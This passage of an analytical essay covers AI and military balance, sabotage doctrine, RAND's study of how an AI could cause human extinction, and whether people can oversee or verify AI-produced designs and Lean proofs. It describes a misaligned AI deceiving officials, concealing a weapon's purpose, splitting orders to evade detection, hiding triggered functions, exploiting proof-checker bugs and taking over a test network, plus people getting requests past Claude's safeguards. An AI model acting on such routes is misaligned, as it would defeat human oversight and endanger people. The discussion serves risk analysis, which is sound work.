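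A short lead may be enough to decide a conflict, depending on how quickly the new weapon can be put to use. At the pace MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, a century of progress in a decade, a six-month lead is worth five years of ordinary research. But a factory could easily take more than six months to produce a new missile in useful numbers. For this reason, Fearon thinks the greatest military benefit may go to the country that uses AI to improve its arms industry most, rather than the one with the best ideas. A short lead is much more dangerous in software, because an attacker can use a new weapon as soon as it works, while defenders may need months to install a fix. The cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI are replacing is one example.

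Some attacks are also easier to carry out than to stop, even when both sides have equally good AI. An engineered virus could spread by itself, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people one at a time. Fearon thinks that if AI let anyone make such a virus, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. He can only hope that AI would be equally good at vaccines and that governments could control access to the dangerous knowledge.

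Missiles also favour the attacker, but this helps to keep the peace because the threat of retaliation deters attack when missiles are so hard to stop. A defence that could protect a city might therefore make its owner less afraid to start a war. AI comparable to the attacker's therefore offers defenders the best protection when they can quickly fix their software or already have the means to retaliate. It offers much less against a weapon that requires them to produce and distribute something new during the attack.

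### Sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think that states will not wait for a rival to build a superintelligence, which could threaten every other state's survival if the rival controlled it and would endanger everyone if the rival lost control. Other states therefore have reason to sabotage the project, first by secretly disrupting the training of its models and, if that fails, by bombing its data centres. Each state knows this, so none should dare to make an all-out bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

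Two cases from the nuclear age show how strong the temptation can be to attack a rival before it gets a new weapon. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack happened, and both countries got the bomb.

Sabotage would also have to come early. As Pimpale points out, destroying data centres achieves little once a rival has trained AI systems that are far enough ahead. Satellite photographs show how many data centres a rival has, but not whether it has found a better training method, so a state could easily act too late or attack a project that was no threat.

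Nuclear deterrence adds to MAIM's problems, because a state that bombs a nuclear power's data centres risks nuclear retaliation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of AI. A state might start one merely because it believed that AGI would give its rival a decisive strategic advantage. If Fearon is right that AGI would not let anyone conquer a nuclear power, the states would be fighting over an advantage that AGI could not provide.

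### RAND's study of extinction

A misaligned AI system might have a reason to kill everyone, which even a state that wants to dominate the world does not. In May 2025, RAND published a study of whether an AI could succeed in doing so, setting aside whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it.

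RAND researchers examined three ways AI might cause human extinction, starting with nuclear war. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would not kill everyone, because people are too numerous and too widely scattered. The fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's conclusion that there was "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction by this route.

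The second route was disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. Vermeer's team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100% lethality and AI could spread it quickly around the world. The AI would then have to find and kill the people in communities that had isolated themselves. The team could not tell whether this was likely to work and did not rule it out.

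The third was deliberate heating of the planet. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes each year, could leave nowhere habitable. Carbon dioxide would not be enough, since people could move towards the poles. The study called this a true extinction threat but found it unclear how AI would help cause it. Somebody would have to produce the gases on an enormous scale for years without other countries noticing or stopping it.

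On any of the routes, an AI would need four things:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the necessary physical systems, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running after the people who maintained it were dead

Vermeer thinks an AI that lacked any one of these would fail, but that developers could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. The study also notes that an attacker could combine the routes, for instance by releasing a pathogen and then bombing the places where people had survived.

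The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI would not be limited to three routes that humans had thought of. This is true but hard to test, because no list of routes could answer it. The Observatory's better objection is that an AI could take control first, which requires far fewer deaths, and decide what to do with people later. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, after which the Netherlands surrendered, although the bombing had killed only about 1,150 of its nine million people, or roughly 0.01%.

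The comparison leaves out the German army, which was already in the country and could enforce the surrender. An AI would need robots or people willing to work for it to do the same. The Dutch government also continued the war from London, and Allied armies freed the country five years later. But if an AI had defeated every country, no allies would be left to free them.

### An attacker with no territory

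Mitre's fourth security problem is an AI that acts on its own, outside human control, and resists being turned off. Fearon says he has no considered view on this problem, and most of his case for deterrence does not apply to it. North Korea's missiles protect it because the countries that might invade have cities to lose. An AI has no cities, and although it needs data centres, copies of it could be running in many countries, including the one it is attacking, on machines that hospitals and banks also use.

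Such an AI would not need to find any submarines or destroy any nuclear weapons, because its opponents would have nothing to aim those weapons at. They might not know that an AI was responsible. If a cyberattack appeared to come from China, the United States might retaliate against China. Among other dangers, the RAND study considered an AI that feeds officials false messages or false technical data until they decide to use nuclear weapons themselves.

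However, an AI with no territory also has no mines, factories, power stations or soldiers. It would have to hire, deceive or threaten people to get anything built, and any of them could expose it. Until robots can keep the electricity on and replace broken chips, the AI would need people to do this work, and killing them would also destroy the AI. This dependence restrains it much as the fear of retaliation restrains a state. But it only gives the AI a reason to keep people alive, which it could do while forcing them to obey.

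## What it means for people not to understand a design

An AI system that needed people to build its weapons would have good reason to keep them from understanding what they were building. People can fail to understand a design in four ways:

- They would never have thought of it.
- They can use it but cannot say why it works.
- They could follow it, but only with more time than they have.
- They do not recognise what it is for.

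A design can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others, and some of them threaten control much more than others.

### Designs nobody would have thought of

LIGO, an American observatory, detects ripples in space-time called gravitational waves by sending laser light along pairs of four-kilometre arms. A passing wave changes the relative length of the arms by less than the width of a proton. Physicists spent decades refining the design. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023; published in *Physical Review X* in 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari used software to look for a better one.

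Ten mirrors and beam splitters can form more than 100 million layouts, which is too many to test one by one. The three physicists instead simulated a grid full of optical components with adjustable properties. A perfectly transparent mirror has the same effect as no mirror, so a single grid could represent an enormous range of detectors. Their program began with thousands of settings, many of them random, adjusted them to make the simulated detector more sensitive, and removed components that made no difference.

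After about 1.5 million processor-hours, the program had found more than 50 designs that were better than LIGO Voyager, a next-generation detector that human experts had designed. They were better even after the physicists had tuned Voyager for the same frequencies. The best design for studying neutron stars just after they merge was 4.1 times as sensitive on average. It could therefore detect mergers 4.1 times as far away, which covers 4.1³, or about 69, times as much space, so it might record 69 times as many mergers. These figures come from simulations that left some things out. The physicists later found that some of their simplified designs had far too much thermal noise, and had to optimise them again with more space between the mirrors.

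Rana Adhikari said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that the AI's first designs were "really not comprehensible by people". Even after the team tidied them up, he would have called one ridiculous if a student had brought it to him. The team took months to work out that the design sent light around an extra three-kilometre ring before it reached the detector. The ring probably relied on a theory that Russian physicists had published decades earlier and nobody had tried in an experiment.

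Krenn was similarly surprised when another of his group's programs designed an experiment to entangle particles that had never interacted. He was convinced the design was wrong. A mathematical analysis showed that it should work, and in December 2024 a team in China reported building it successfully.

A surprising design threatens people who first encounter it as its target, because they will have prepared only for attacks their own experts could imagine. If people can study the design before anyone uses it, it doesn't threaten their control. Experts may miss such designs even in a field they know well, just as thousands of physicists who had thought about the LIGO gravitational-wave detector for 40 years missed ideas that a fairly simple search program found.

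How hard a design is to understand depends partly on the program that produces it. Scientific American reported in 2021 that Krenn's group had needed days or even weeks to make sense of designs from an early program called MELVIN. Its successor, THESEUS, was far faster and produced designs they could understand almost immediately. But a design that is easier to understand can perform worse. Krenn and colleagues gave up half the sensitivity of their neutron-star detector to get a version simple enough to explain. A military in an arms race might be less willing than astronomers to accept that loss.

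### Designs that work for unknown reasons

In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, produced an electronic circuit that he could not fully explain. He used a chip made of small cells that a computer can rewire. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes his attempt to make 100 cells in one corner of the chip tell a low tone from a high one. Many people thought this was impossible. The circuit had no clock to time the signals, and each cell reacted about 100,000 times too fast to be an obvious timer.

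Thompson left the design of the circuit to a genetic algorithm, a method that imitates natural selection. A computer generated 50 random configurations, tried each on the real chip, and combined and mutated the better ones to make the next 50. After about 4,100 generations, one circuit separated the tones without visible errors. The experiment took two to three weeks.

To find out which cells mattered, he held them one after another at a constant output and checked whether the circuit still worked. The circuit needed only 32 cells, and some of those had no wired path to its output. When he held one cell constant whose output was not connected to anything, performance collapsed. He suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

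Engineers keep a circuit understandable by dividing it into parts and limiting how the parts interact. The genetic algorithm was not limited this way, and it kept any physical effect that raised the circuit's score.

The circuit was also fragile in ways its score did not reflect. It worked across the roughly 10°C range in which it had evolved, but made errors when Thompson heated the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. When he moved the configuration to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and it took another 100 generations of evolution to produce a perfect circuit there.

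In 2024, a team led by Kaushik Sengupta, an electrical engineer at Princeton, reported radio chips designed by AI. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," he said. Designers of radio chips usually adjust circuits they know to meet new demands. Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025) explains that Sengupta's team starts with the demands and lets AI work backwards to a layout. Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* quotes him comparing one amplifier to "an arbitrary pattern or perhaps a QR code". The prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency.

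Engineers know the equations that govern these chips and can simulate how the signal moves through the metal. But they lack a shorter explanation of what each patch of metal contributes, or of what would happen if they changed it.

People have long relied on things they could not explain. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane discovered in 1971 how it reduces inflammation. They learned the right doses and many of the side effects from experience. But nobody had designed aspirin to behave well in trials and differently later. A misaligned AI system could give a device a function that stays off until a certain date or signal. Testing can show that an unexplained design is safe enough to use if its faults are accidental, but it is much less reassuring if the designer may be hiding something.

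### Designs that take too long to follow

After OpenAI released hundreds of proofs in October 2026, some mathematicians complained that the proofs offered no insight. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) suggested that such a proof may have an equivalent version that people would find easier to understand. He draws on his 1980s doctoral thesis about getting computers to understand programs. His main measure of comprehensibility is length, not counting the definitions and theorems that readers already know. If an AI repeats an argument 20 times, somebody can shorten the proof by stating the argument once, naming it and referring back to it.

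Rewriting can shorten a proof only so far. No computable formula can use the length of a theorem to give an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. If one existed, a computer could decide whether any statement was provable by checking every possible proof up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this. So for some theorems that are short to state, even the shortest proof is enormously long.

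People can also fall behind because there are too many designs, even when no single one is too hard to understand. A mathematician who mastered one manuscript a week would need almost 14 years to get through OpenAI's 722, and programmers have the same trouble when AI writes code faster than they can read it. Suppose an AI system produces ten weapon designs a month, and a review team can understand any of them but has time for only two a month. After a year, 96 designs will be waiting for review.

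The reviewers must then either approve designs they have not understood or hold up the programme. Holding it up preserves control. The LIGO physicists could spend months on one detector because nothing terrible would happen in the meantime. But a government may be unwilling to wait if it believes a rival is about to deploy the same weapon, and it cannot wait if it is under attack. Lack of time therefore endangers control when people cannot delay, or think they cannot.

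### Designs whose purpose people do not recognise

People who do not recognise that a design is a weapon may approve it, pay for it and build it without realising that they are deciding whether to make a weapon. This threatens control more directly than the other failures, because inspections, export controls and bans all depend on somebody recognising what they cover.

In August 2026 the trading firm Jane Street published the physical layout of a small chip and challenged readers to work out what it did. According to its *Results from the ASIC puzzle*, the firm gave them no circuit diagram or names for the internal signals. In *Reverse engineering an ASIC*, van Driel and Post explain how they solved it. They could not tell from the shapes alone which layers were metal and which were silicon. But the components' names began with the name of a publicly documented manufacturing process, so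 they could look up the layers and components and then trace the circuit. An AI system trying to disguise a chip would not have to leave such labels or use standard components.

Specialists may understand every step of a design and still not recognise its purpose. In 2006 the American standards agency NIST approved a random-number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, that used constants whose origin nobody had explained. The following year Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret number that would let them predict the output and break encryption that relied on the generator. Cryptographers could follow all the arithmetic but could not determine from it whether anybody had such a number. NIST advised against using the generator in 2013, after news reports based on leaked documents suggested that the National Security Agency had planted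 a back door.

Dividing up the work is another way to conceal its purpose. The missile developers in Yemen got some requests past Claude's safeguards this way. A misaligned AI system could do the same to people by ordering parts from a dozen companies, each making something ordinary. Customs officers and police already look for suspicious patterns of orders, but they need some idea of what the parts might be used to build together.

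### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

If an AI system has knowledge that people lack, people may be able to learn it. AlphaZero, a program developed by Google DeepMind, became far better at chess than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, published in *PNAS* in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero that the best human players could learn from.

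AlphaZero represents every chess position as a long list of numbers, and the team searched these lists for patterns that might correspond to concepts. The journal version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), compares this search to finding a needle in a haystack, because there are so many possible patterns. The team used optimisation to find patterns that were stronger in the lines of play AlphaZero preferred than in those it rejected. They kept a concept only if another AI system could learn it from examples and it contained something missing from human games.

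In the experiment, four top grandmasters each worked on 36 to 48 puzzles in three phases. They first tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better in the last phase than in the first, although they did not learn one of the concepts.

This is good evidence that people can learn some superhuman knowledge, but weak evidence about how much. With so few puzzles, one or two lucky answers would noticeably change a player's score, and without an untaught group for comparison, we can't tell how much of the gain came from practice alone. The players also learned to find AlphaZero's moves from examples, not from explanations in words, so they may have been able to use a concept but not explain why it worked.

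Teaching people to understand an AI-designed weapon would be harder than teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's chess concepts. The grandmasters were among the best players in the world, the researchers could examine the program's internal workings, and nothing in its training rewarded misleading people. A grandmaster who has learned a few of these concepts is still far weaker than AlphaZero, so anyone who wanted to approve each of its moves would have to take most of them on trust.

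*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different chess program of grandmaster strength and found that much of what happens inside it does not match human ideas. Its early layers represented concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strong play, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%. For a yes-or-no concept, 50% is no better than guessing. The deeper layers might represent ideas that people have not named but could usefully learn, or they might contain calculations that no simple idea sums up and that would not be worth teaching.

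### Whether some things are beyond human minds

The physicist David Deutsch holds that people can understand anything that can be explained, given enough time and the right tools. His argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) starts from the result that a universal computer can carry out any calculation that any other computer can, if it has enough time and memory. A person with pencil and paper can do so too. On this view, an AI system can be faster than people and remember more, but it cannot think a kind of thought that they cannot, and they can make up for its advantages with computers of their own. Deutsch also argues that believing in a part of nature that nobody could ever explain is no better than believing in the supernatural.

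The argument is weakest where it moves from calculating to understanding. A clerk who followed a superintelligent program by hand for billions of years would produce its answers, but need not understand any of them. Deutsch relies here on a second claim, that people are also universal in their ability to create explanations. Science has explained the insides of stars, which are nothing like the world in which human brains evolved, but such successes cannot show that people could explain everything.

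The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks there is at least one thing that humans cannot understand. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it. Monkeys are closed to much that humans understand, and he sees no reason why humans should be the first animals without such limits. His main example is whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. He argues that people cannot form a concept linking the brain to consciousness, because introspection reveals nothing about neurons and observing brains never reveals consciousness. He thinks the missing property is natural and that a different kind of mind might find it simple.

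Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, replied that the comparison with monkeys is misleading because a monkey does not even understand the question of what an electron is. Humans can at least state the problems that McGinn thinks they cannot solve, which suggests they have some of the necessary concepts. Even if McGinn is right about consciousness, the special difficulty he describes does not arise for a weapon, because a weapon is a physical object with effects that people can observe.

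*The AI Revolution* (Urban, 2015) compares people facing a superintelligent machine to chimpanzees facing a skyscraper. A chimpanzee can see the building but cannot grasp that anyone built it, and making its brain thousands of times faster would not help. Urban imagines intelligence as a staircase on which a machine two steps above people would be as far beyond them as they are beyond chimpanzees. It could do things that people would not understand "even if the machine tried to explain it to us".

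Deutsch would answer that only one step on the staircase matters, and that humans have already climbed it. Language, writing and mathematics let people build up ideas that no single brain could hold, and chimpanzees have nothing comparable. The evidence so far fits Deutsch better than Urban. AI systems have found proofs that mathematicians had failed to find for decades, but the proofs are written in human mathematical language and people can follow them. However, these systems learned from human writing and are not two steps above humans on the staircase, so their work is weak evidence about whether people could understand a much stronger mind.

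### Options that people cannot foresee

Yudkowsky's argument does not require anything to be beyond human minds. He points out that if you could predict every move of a much stronger chess player, you would play just as well, so you can predict that you will lose but not how. A superintelligence could not beat a careful child at noughts and crosses. In chess, you at least know all the rules, so your opponent cannot win by a kind of move you have never heard of. But the real world has many regularities that people have not discovered, and a stronger mind could use them.

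He illustrates this with an air conditioner. Someone from the Middle Ages could study a complete plan for one, and even build it, without expecting cold air to come out. They would not know how a fluid's temperature changes as it expands and evaporates, which the design depends on. On this argument, inspecting a plan is of limited use if the inspector does not know the laws that make it work.

Physicists already know the basic laws governing ordinary matter, but they don't know all the consequences of those laws, so many such surprises may remain. The physics of Thompson's circuit was familiar in 1996, yet the circuit depended on effects that chip designers deliberately leave out of their models. Biology, large computer networks and human psychology probably have many more regularities of this kind. This argument is weaker for a simple plan whose effects people can work out or test, such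 as a stronger concrete wall.

The medieval builder could also learn how gases and liquids behave, given a teacher and a few months. So Yudkowsky can be right that people will not foresee a superintelligence's options even if Deutsch is right that they could understand each one afterwards.

### Whether time is enough to make the danger real

The 2014 warning does not depend on McGinn or Urban being right. If people need a year to understand a design but have a week to decide about it, oversight that relies on understanding will fail just as it would if they could never understand it. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest takeover of the Zero Energy test network took just over five hours, so a defender who needed a month to understand the attack would still have lost the network.

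The philosophical dispute matters more for choosing a remedy. If Deutsch is right that people can eventually understand any design, governments can gain safety by slowing development, funding research that makes designs readable, and training people to follow them. If some designs are permanently beyond people, no delay will be long enough for those, and governments will have to either refuse to build them or find safeguards that work without understanding.

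Deutsch's optimism also depends on people having tools, and by December 2026 the best tools for explaining a complicated design are other AI systems. A reviewer who asks one of them to explain a weapon can fairly safely believe the explanation if there is a way to check it, as Krenn's group checked the entanglement design with a separate mathematical analysis. Without a check, an explanation designed to mislead people can make them feel that they understand the weapon.

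## Checking a result without understanding it

Splitting 8,051 into two smaller factors takes patience. If you try the prime numbers in order, the first that divides it is the 23rd, 83. But if somebody tells you the answer is 83 × 97, you can confirm it with one multiplication, without knowing how they found it. The difference in effort is much greater with larger numbers. In 2020 researchers factored a 250-digit number, which took as much computing as one processor core could do in about 2,700 years. A laptop can check their answer in a tiny fraction of a second.

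Some people hope that human oversight can rely on this difference. A supervisor who could never have found a result, and cannot follow the reasoning behind it, could still accept it if it passes a reliable check and reject it otherwise. The comprehension gap would then matter much less. The supervisor would also need a specification, an exact statement of what the result must satisfy. In the example above, the specification is that the result must be two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051.

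### A proof that nobody had read

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He published about 17 million lines of code in the programming language Lean, but no paper explaining the proof. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that volunteers who unpacked the archive counted 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and found no explanatory comments. Alpöge admitted that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument, so nobody could explain it from beginning to end.

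The argument is based on a method that proved a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis. That method relies on multiplicity, which means that a root can count more than once, as x = 3 counts twice for (x − 3)². Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge proposed combining two approaches that had worked in a toy version of the problem, and Claude then suggested how to imitate multiplicity with a very long chain of transformations called theta lifts. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

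Newspapers around the world repeated a figure from a footnote in Alpöge's announcement, which said that a written version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. He soon apologised and said that the figure was a joke. *« C'était une blague »* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that he also conceded that his code was full of rubbish but stood by the proof. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages. *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！*, in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (2026), reports instead that Alpöge had not made the pages up but thought the text too padded to serve as a proof. The text's first theorem stated that a number other than 1/2 must be either larger or smaller than 1/2.

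Neither figure shows how long the argument has to be. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length. They also made a more readable version of 300,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the shorter version passed every check the next day.

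### How Lean checks a proof

Lean, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) dates to 2013, relies on a small program called the kernel. The kernel tests each step of a proof against a fixed set of logical rules. A simplified proof that the sum of two even numbers is even might go like this:

1. a = 2m and b = 2n, by the definition of "even".
2. So a + b = 2m + 2n.
3. 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), by a rule of arithmetic that Lean has already proved.
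4. So a + b is even, by the definition of "even".

If line 3 had 2mn instead of 2(m + n), the kernel would reject the proof, whether its author was a student, a Fields medallist or an AI system trying to cheat. A longer proof needs more of these small checks, but none of them depends on the overall plan, so the kernel works just as well on an argument that no person can follow.

A successful check still leaves room for mistakes and tricks. Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published four questions that people should ask about Lean code, particularly when an AI system wrote it:

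- Does the statement in Lean match the theorem that mathematicians have in mind?
- Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
- Does the code prove exactly that statement?
- Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard showed how easily a formal statement can be wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The same statement is false for Lean's "natural numbers", because they include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would notice this at once, but some statements need thousands of lines of definitions. When the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem's statement depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully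 checked some of the hardest definitions.

The Riemann hypothesis was much easier to state. Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already described a formal version for Mathlib, a library of mathematics that human experts check. In words, the hypothesis is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. A number theorist can compare the formal version with the textbook one in a minute. The formal version also predates the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof work.

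Compiling the code mainly takes a large computer. Buzzard's computer had earlier run out of memory compiling Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the company had to lend him a machine with 96 cores. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code within a day.

A huge body of code could also hide a redefined term, so that a theorem called "Riemann hypothesis" means something trivial. To rule this out, volunteers put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib. Two independent programs then confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Sutherland (2026) found in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added an extra assumption.

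A kernel bug was a real concern. In August 2026 Lean's developers had described one that let the kernel accept a proof of a contradiction, from which anything follows. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, they posted a fix one hour after hearing of it. But a repository involved in the case, about the Collatz conjecture (another famous open problem), had also got past a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker. A second checker therefore may not catch what the first one misses.

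Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen any agent do this unless asked. He responded by building con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

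Con-leche accepted Alpöge's proof in three minutes and 15 seconds, running 64 threads. Nanoda took 28 minutes. Alpöge and Claude had worked on the proof from 6 October to 16 November. Anyone with a machine that has about 100 gigabytes of memory can download the proof and repeat the check.

The Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof on 21 November. A week earlier, Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, had argued in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that believing Lean is "basically an appeal to authority", because he does not know a result is true until he has studied it himself. Most people who accept the proof are indeed trusting others. But they are trusting several programs that different people wrote and anyone may inspect, so a single dishonest or careless expert could not mislead them all.

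Some people in AI safety are less sure that this will always work. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* announces a wager on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-generated proof will pass Lean's standard comparison tool and then survive at least 48 hours of expert attention. The flaw could be a subtly wrong statement or a bug in Lean. Taking 48 hours to find it would do little harm in mathematics, but could be disastrous if somebody had already switched on a machine in reliance on the proof.

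### What the check leaves out

In August 2026 Claude had produced a result about the same zeta function that people could understand. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros lie on the line where all of them would lie if the Riemann hypothesis were true. Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%. According to Anthropic, an employee who was not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Its first 650 ideas failed. After the employee told it to try again, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half, found the new bound by combining several earlier lines of work, and wrote a paper.

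Two of Anthropic's mathematicians studied the paper and wrote a shorter account for experts. Two outside specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, also examined the paper. Claude also helped produce a formal proof in Lean. Because people understood the method, they could identify the existing ideas it used and judge what else it might achieve. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis. A successful Lean check could not have supported that judgement, because it establishes only that the theorem is true.

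People are now trying to understand the November proof in the same way. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, wrote a 265-page draft guide with the help of three AI systems. The draft reduces the hypothesis to 13 simpler statements but proves none of them outright, so the explanation still has many gaps even though the theorem is certain.

A complete explanation can also fail to match the proof Lean checked. OpenAI published a written argument and a Lean proof for its September result that the equations of fluid flow can develop a singularity. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (October 2026) and found that they did not correspond. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises their warning that when an AI system translates a written proof into Lean, a successful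 check may reveal nothing about the written version.

The formal proof can stand by itself, so this does not make OpenAI's theorem false. But anyone who reads the paper to learn why the theorem holds relies on an argument that Lean never checked. Similarly, an AI system could supply a design for a machine, a valid proof that the design meets its specification, and an easy-to-follow explanation that does not describe how the machine works.

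Buzzard found a simpler mismatch among the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper announced a proof of Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code was one of the paper's corollaries.

Human-readable proofs have weaknesses too. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had already spent months on the draft, but readers using AI models reported problems to Vakil in about eight hours.

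### Whether such proofs are worth having

In September 2026, twenty-five Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, objected to how AI companies were using famous problems as benchmarks. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding, and that the companies' push was harming the field. A company that treats solutions as the goal will produce many true theorems and leave other people to work out what they mean.

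The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that proofs have traditionally been intelligible and shareable, and that a proof must be both to justify believing a theorem. They think a proof is special because a mathematician can, in principle, check it without trusting anybody. They admit that ordinary proofs contain gaps and small mistakes, which mathematicians find by reading and discussing each other's work.

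Their argument is more convincing about what makes mathematics valuable than about what justifies believing a theorem. If Masullo's readable draft and Alpöge's unreadable code had been the only evidence for the Riemann hypothesis, the code would have been far better evidence. Thomas Hales cares most about reliability. He led a long effort to formalize his proof of the Kepler conjecture after referees could not be completely certain of it, and in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) he values mathematics for its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". An engineer who needs a theorem to build something would probably also care most about reliability.

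Tao has treated understanding as a matter of degree. According to Torres, he ranked three AI-assisted results from the same day by how "digested" they were, from a proof that people could read to the Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean. On this view, a proof may start out hard to understand and become clearer as people rewrite it. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) also welcomes formal proofs, but warns that formalizing all of mathematics in a hurry would more likely do lasting damage than good.

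Mathematicians can wait for an explanation without anyone getting hurt. The risk is greater for a supervisor deciding whether to build a device, who may be able to verify that it does one particular thing but, without understanding it, has little idea what else it does.

### Machines, medicines and weapons

Eliezer Yudkowsky took the Riemann proof as a warning. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that the methods behind it should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including the development of better AI. If so, AI will keep advancing fastest where people can most easily check its results. This offers little reassurance, because dangerous designs are harder to check than proofs.

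In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark, one of the four scientists behind the 2014 warning, and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposed extending formal proof to powerful AI and the machines it controls. People would write the requirements, and an AI system would produce a design and a proof that the design meets them. A simple checker would test the proof, and special hardware would run nothing without one. Tegmark and Omohundro pointed out that even a superintelligence cannot prove something false, and they considered this approach the only path to advanced AI that people could control.

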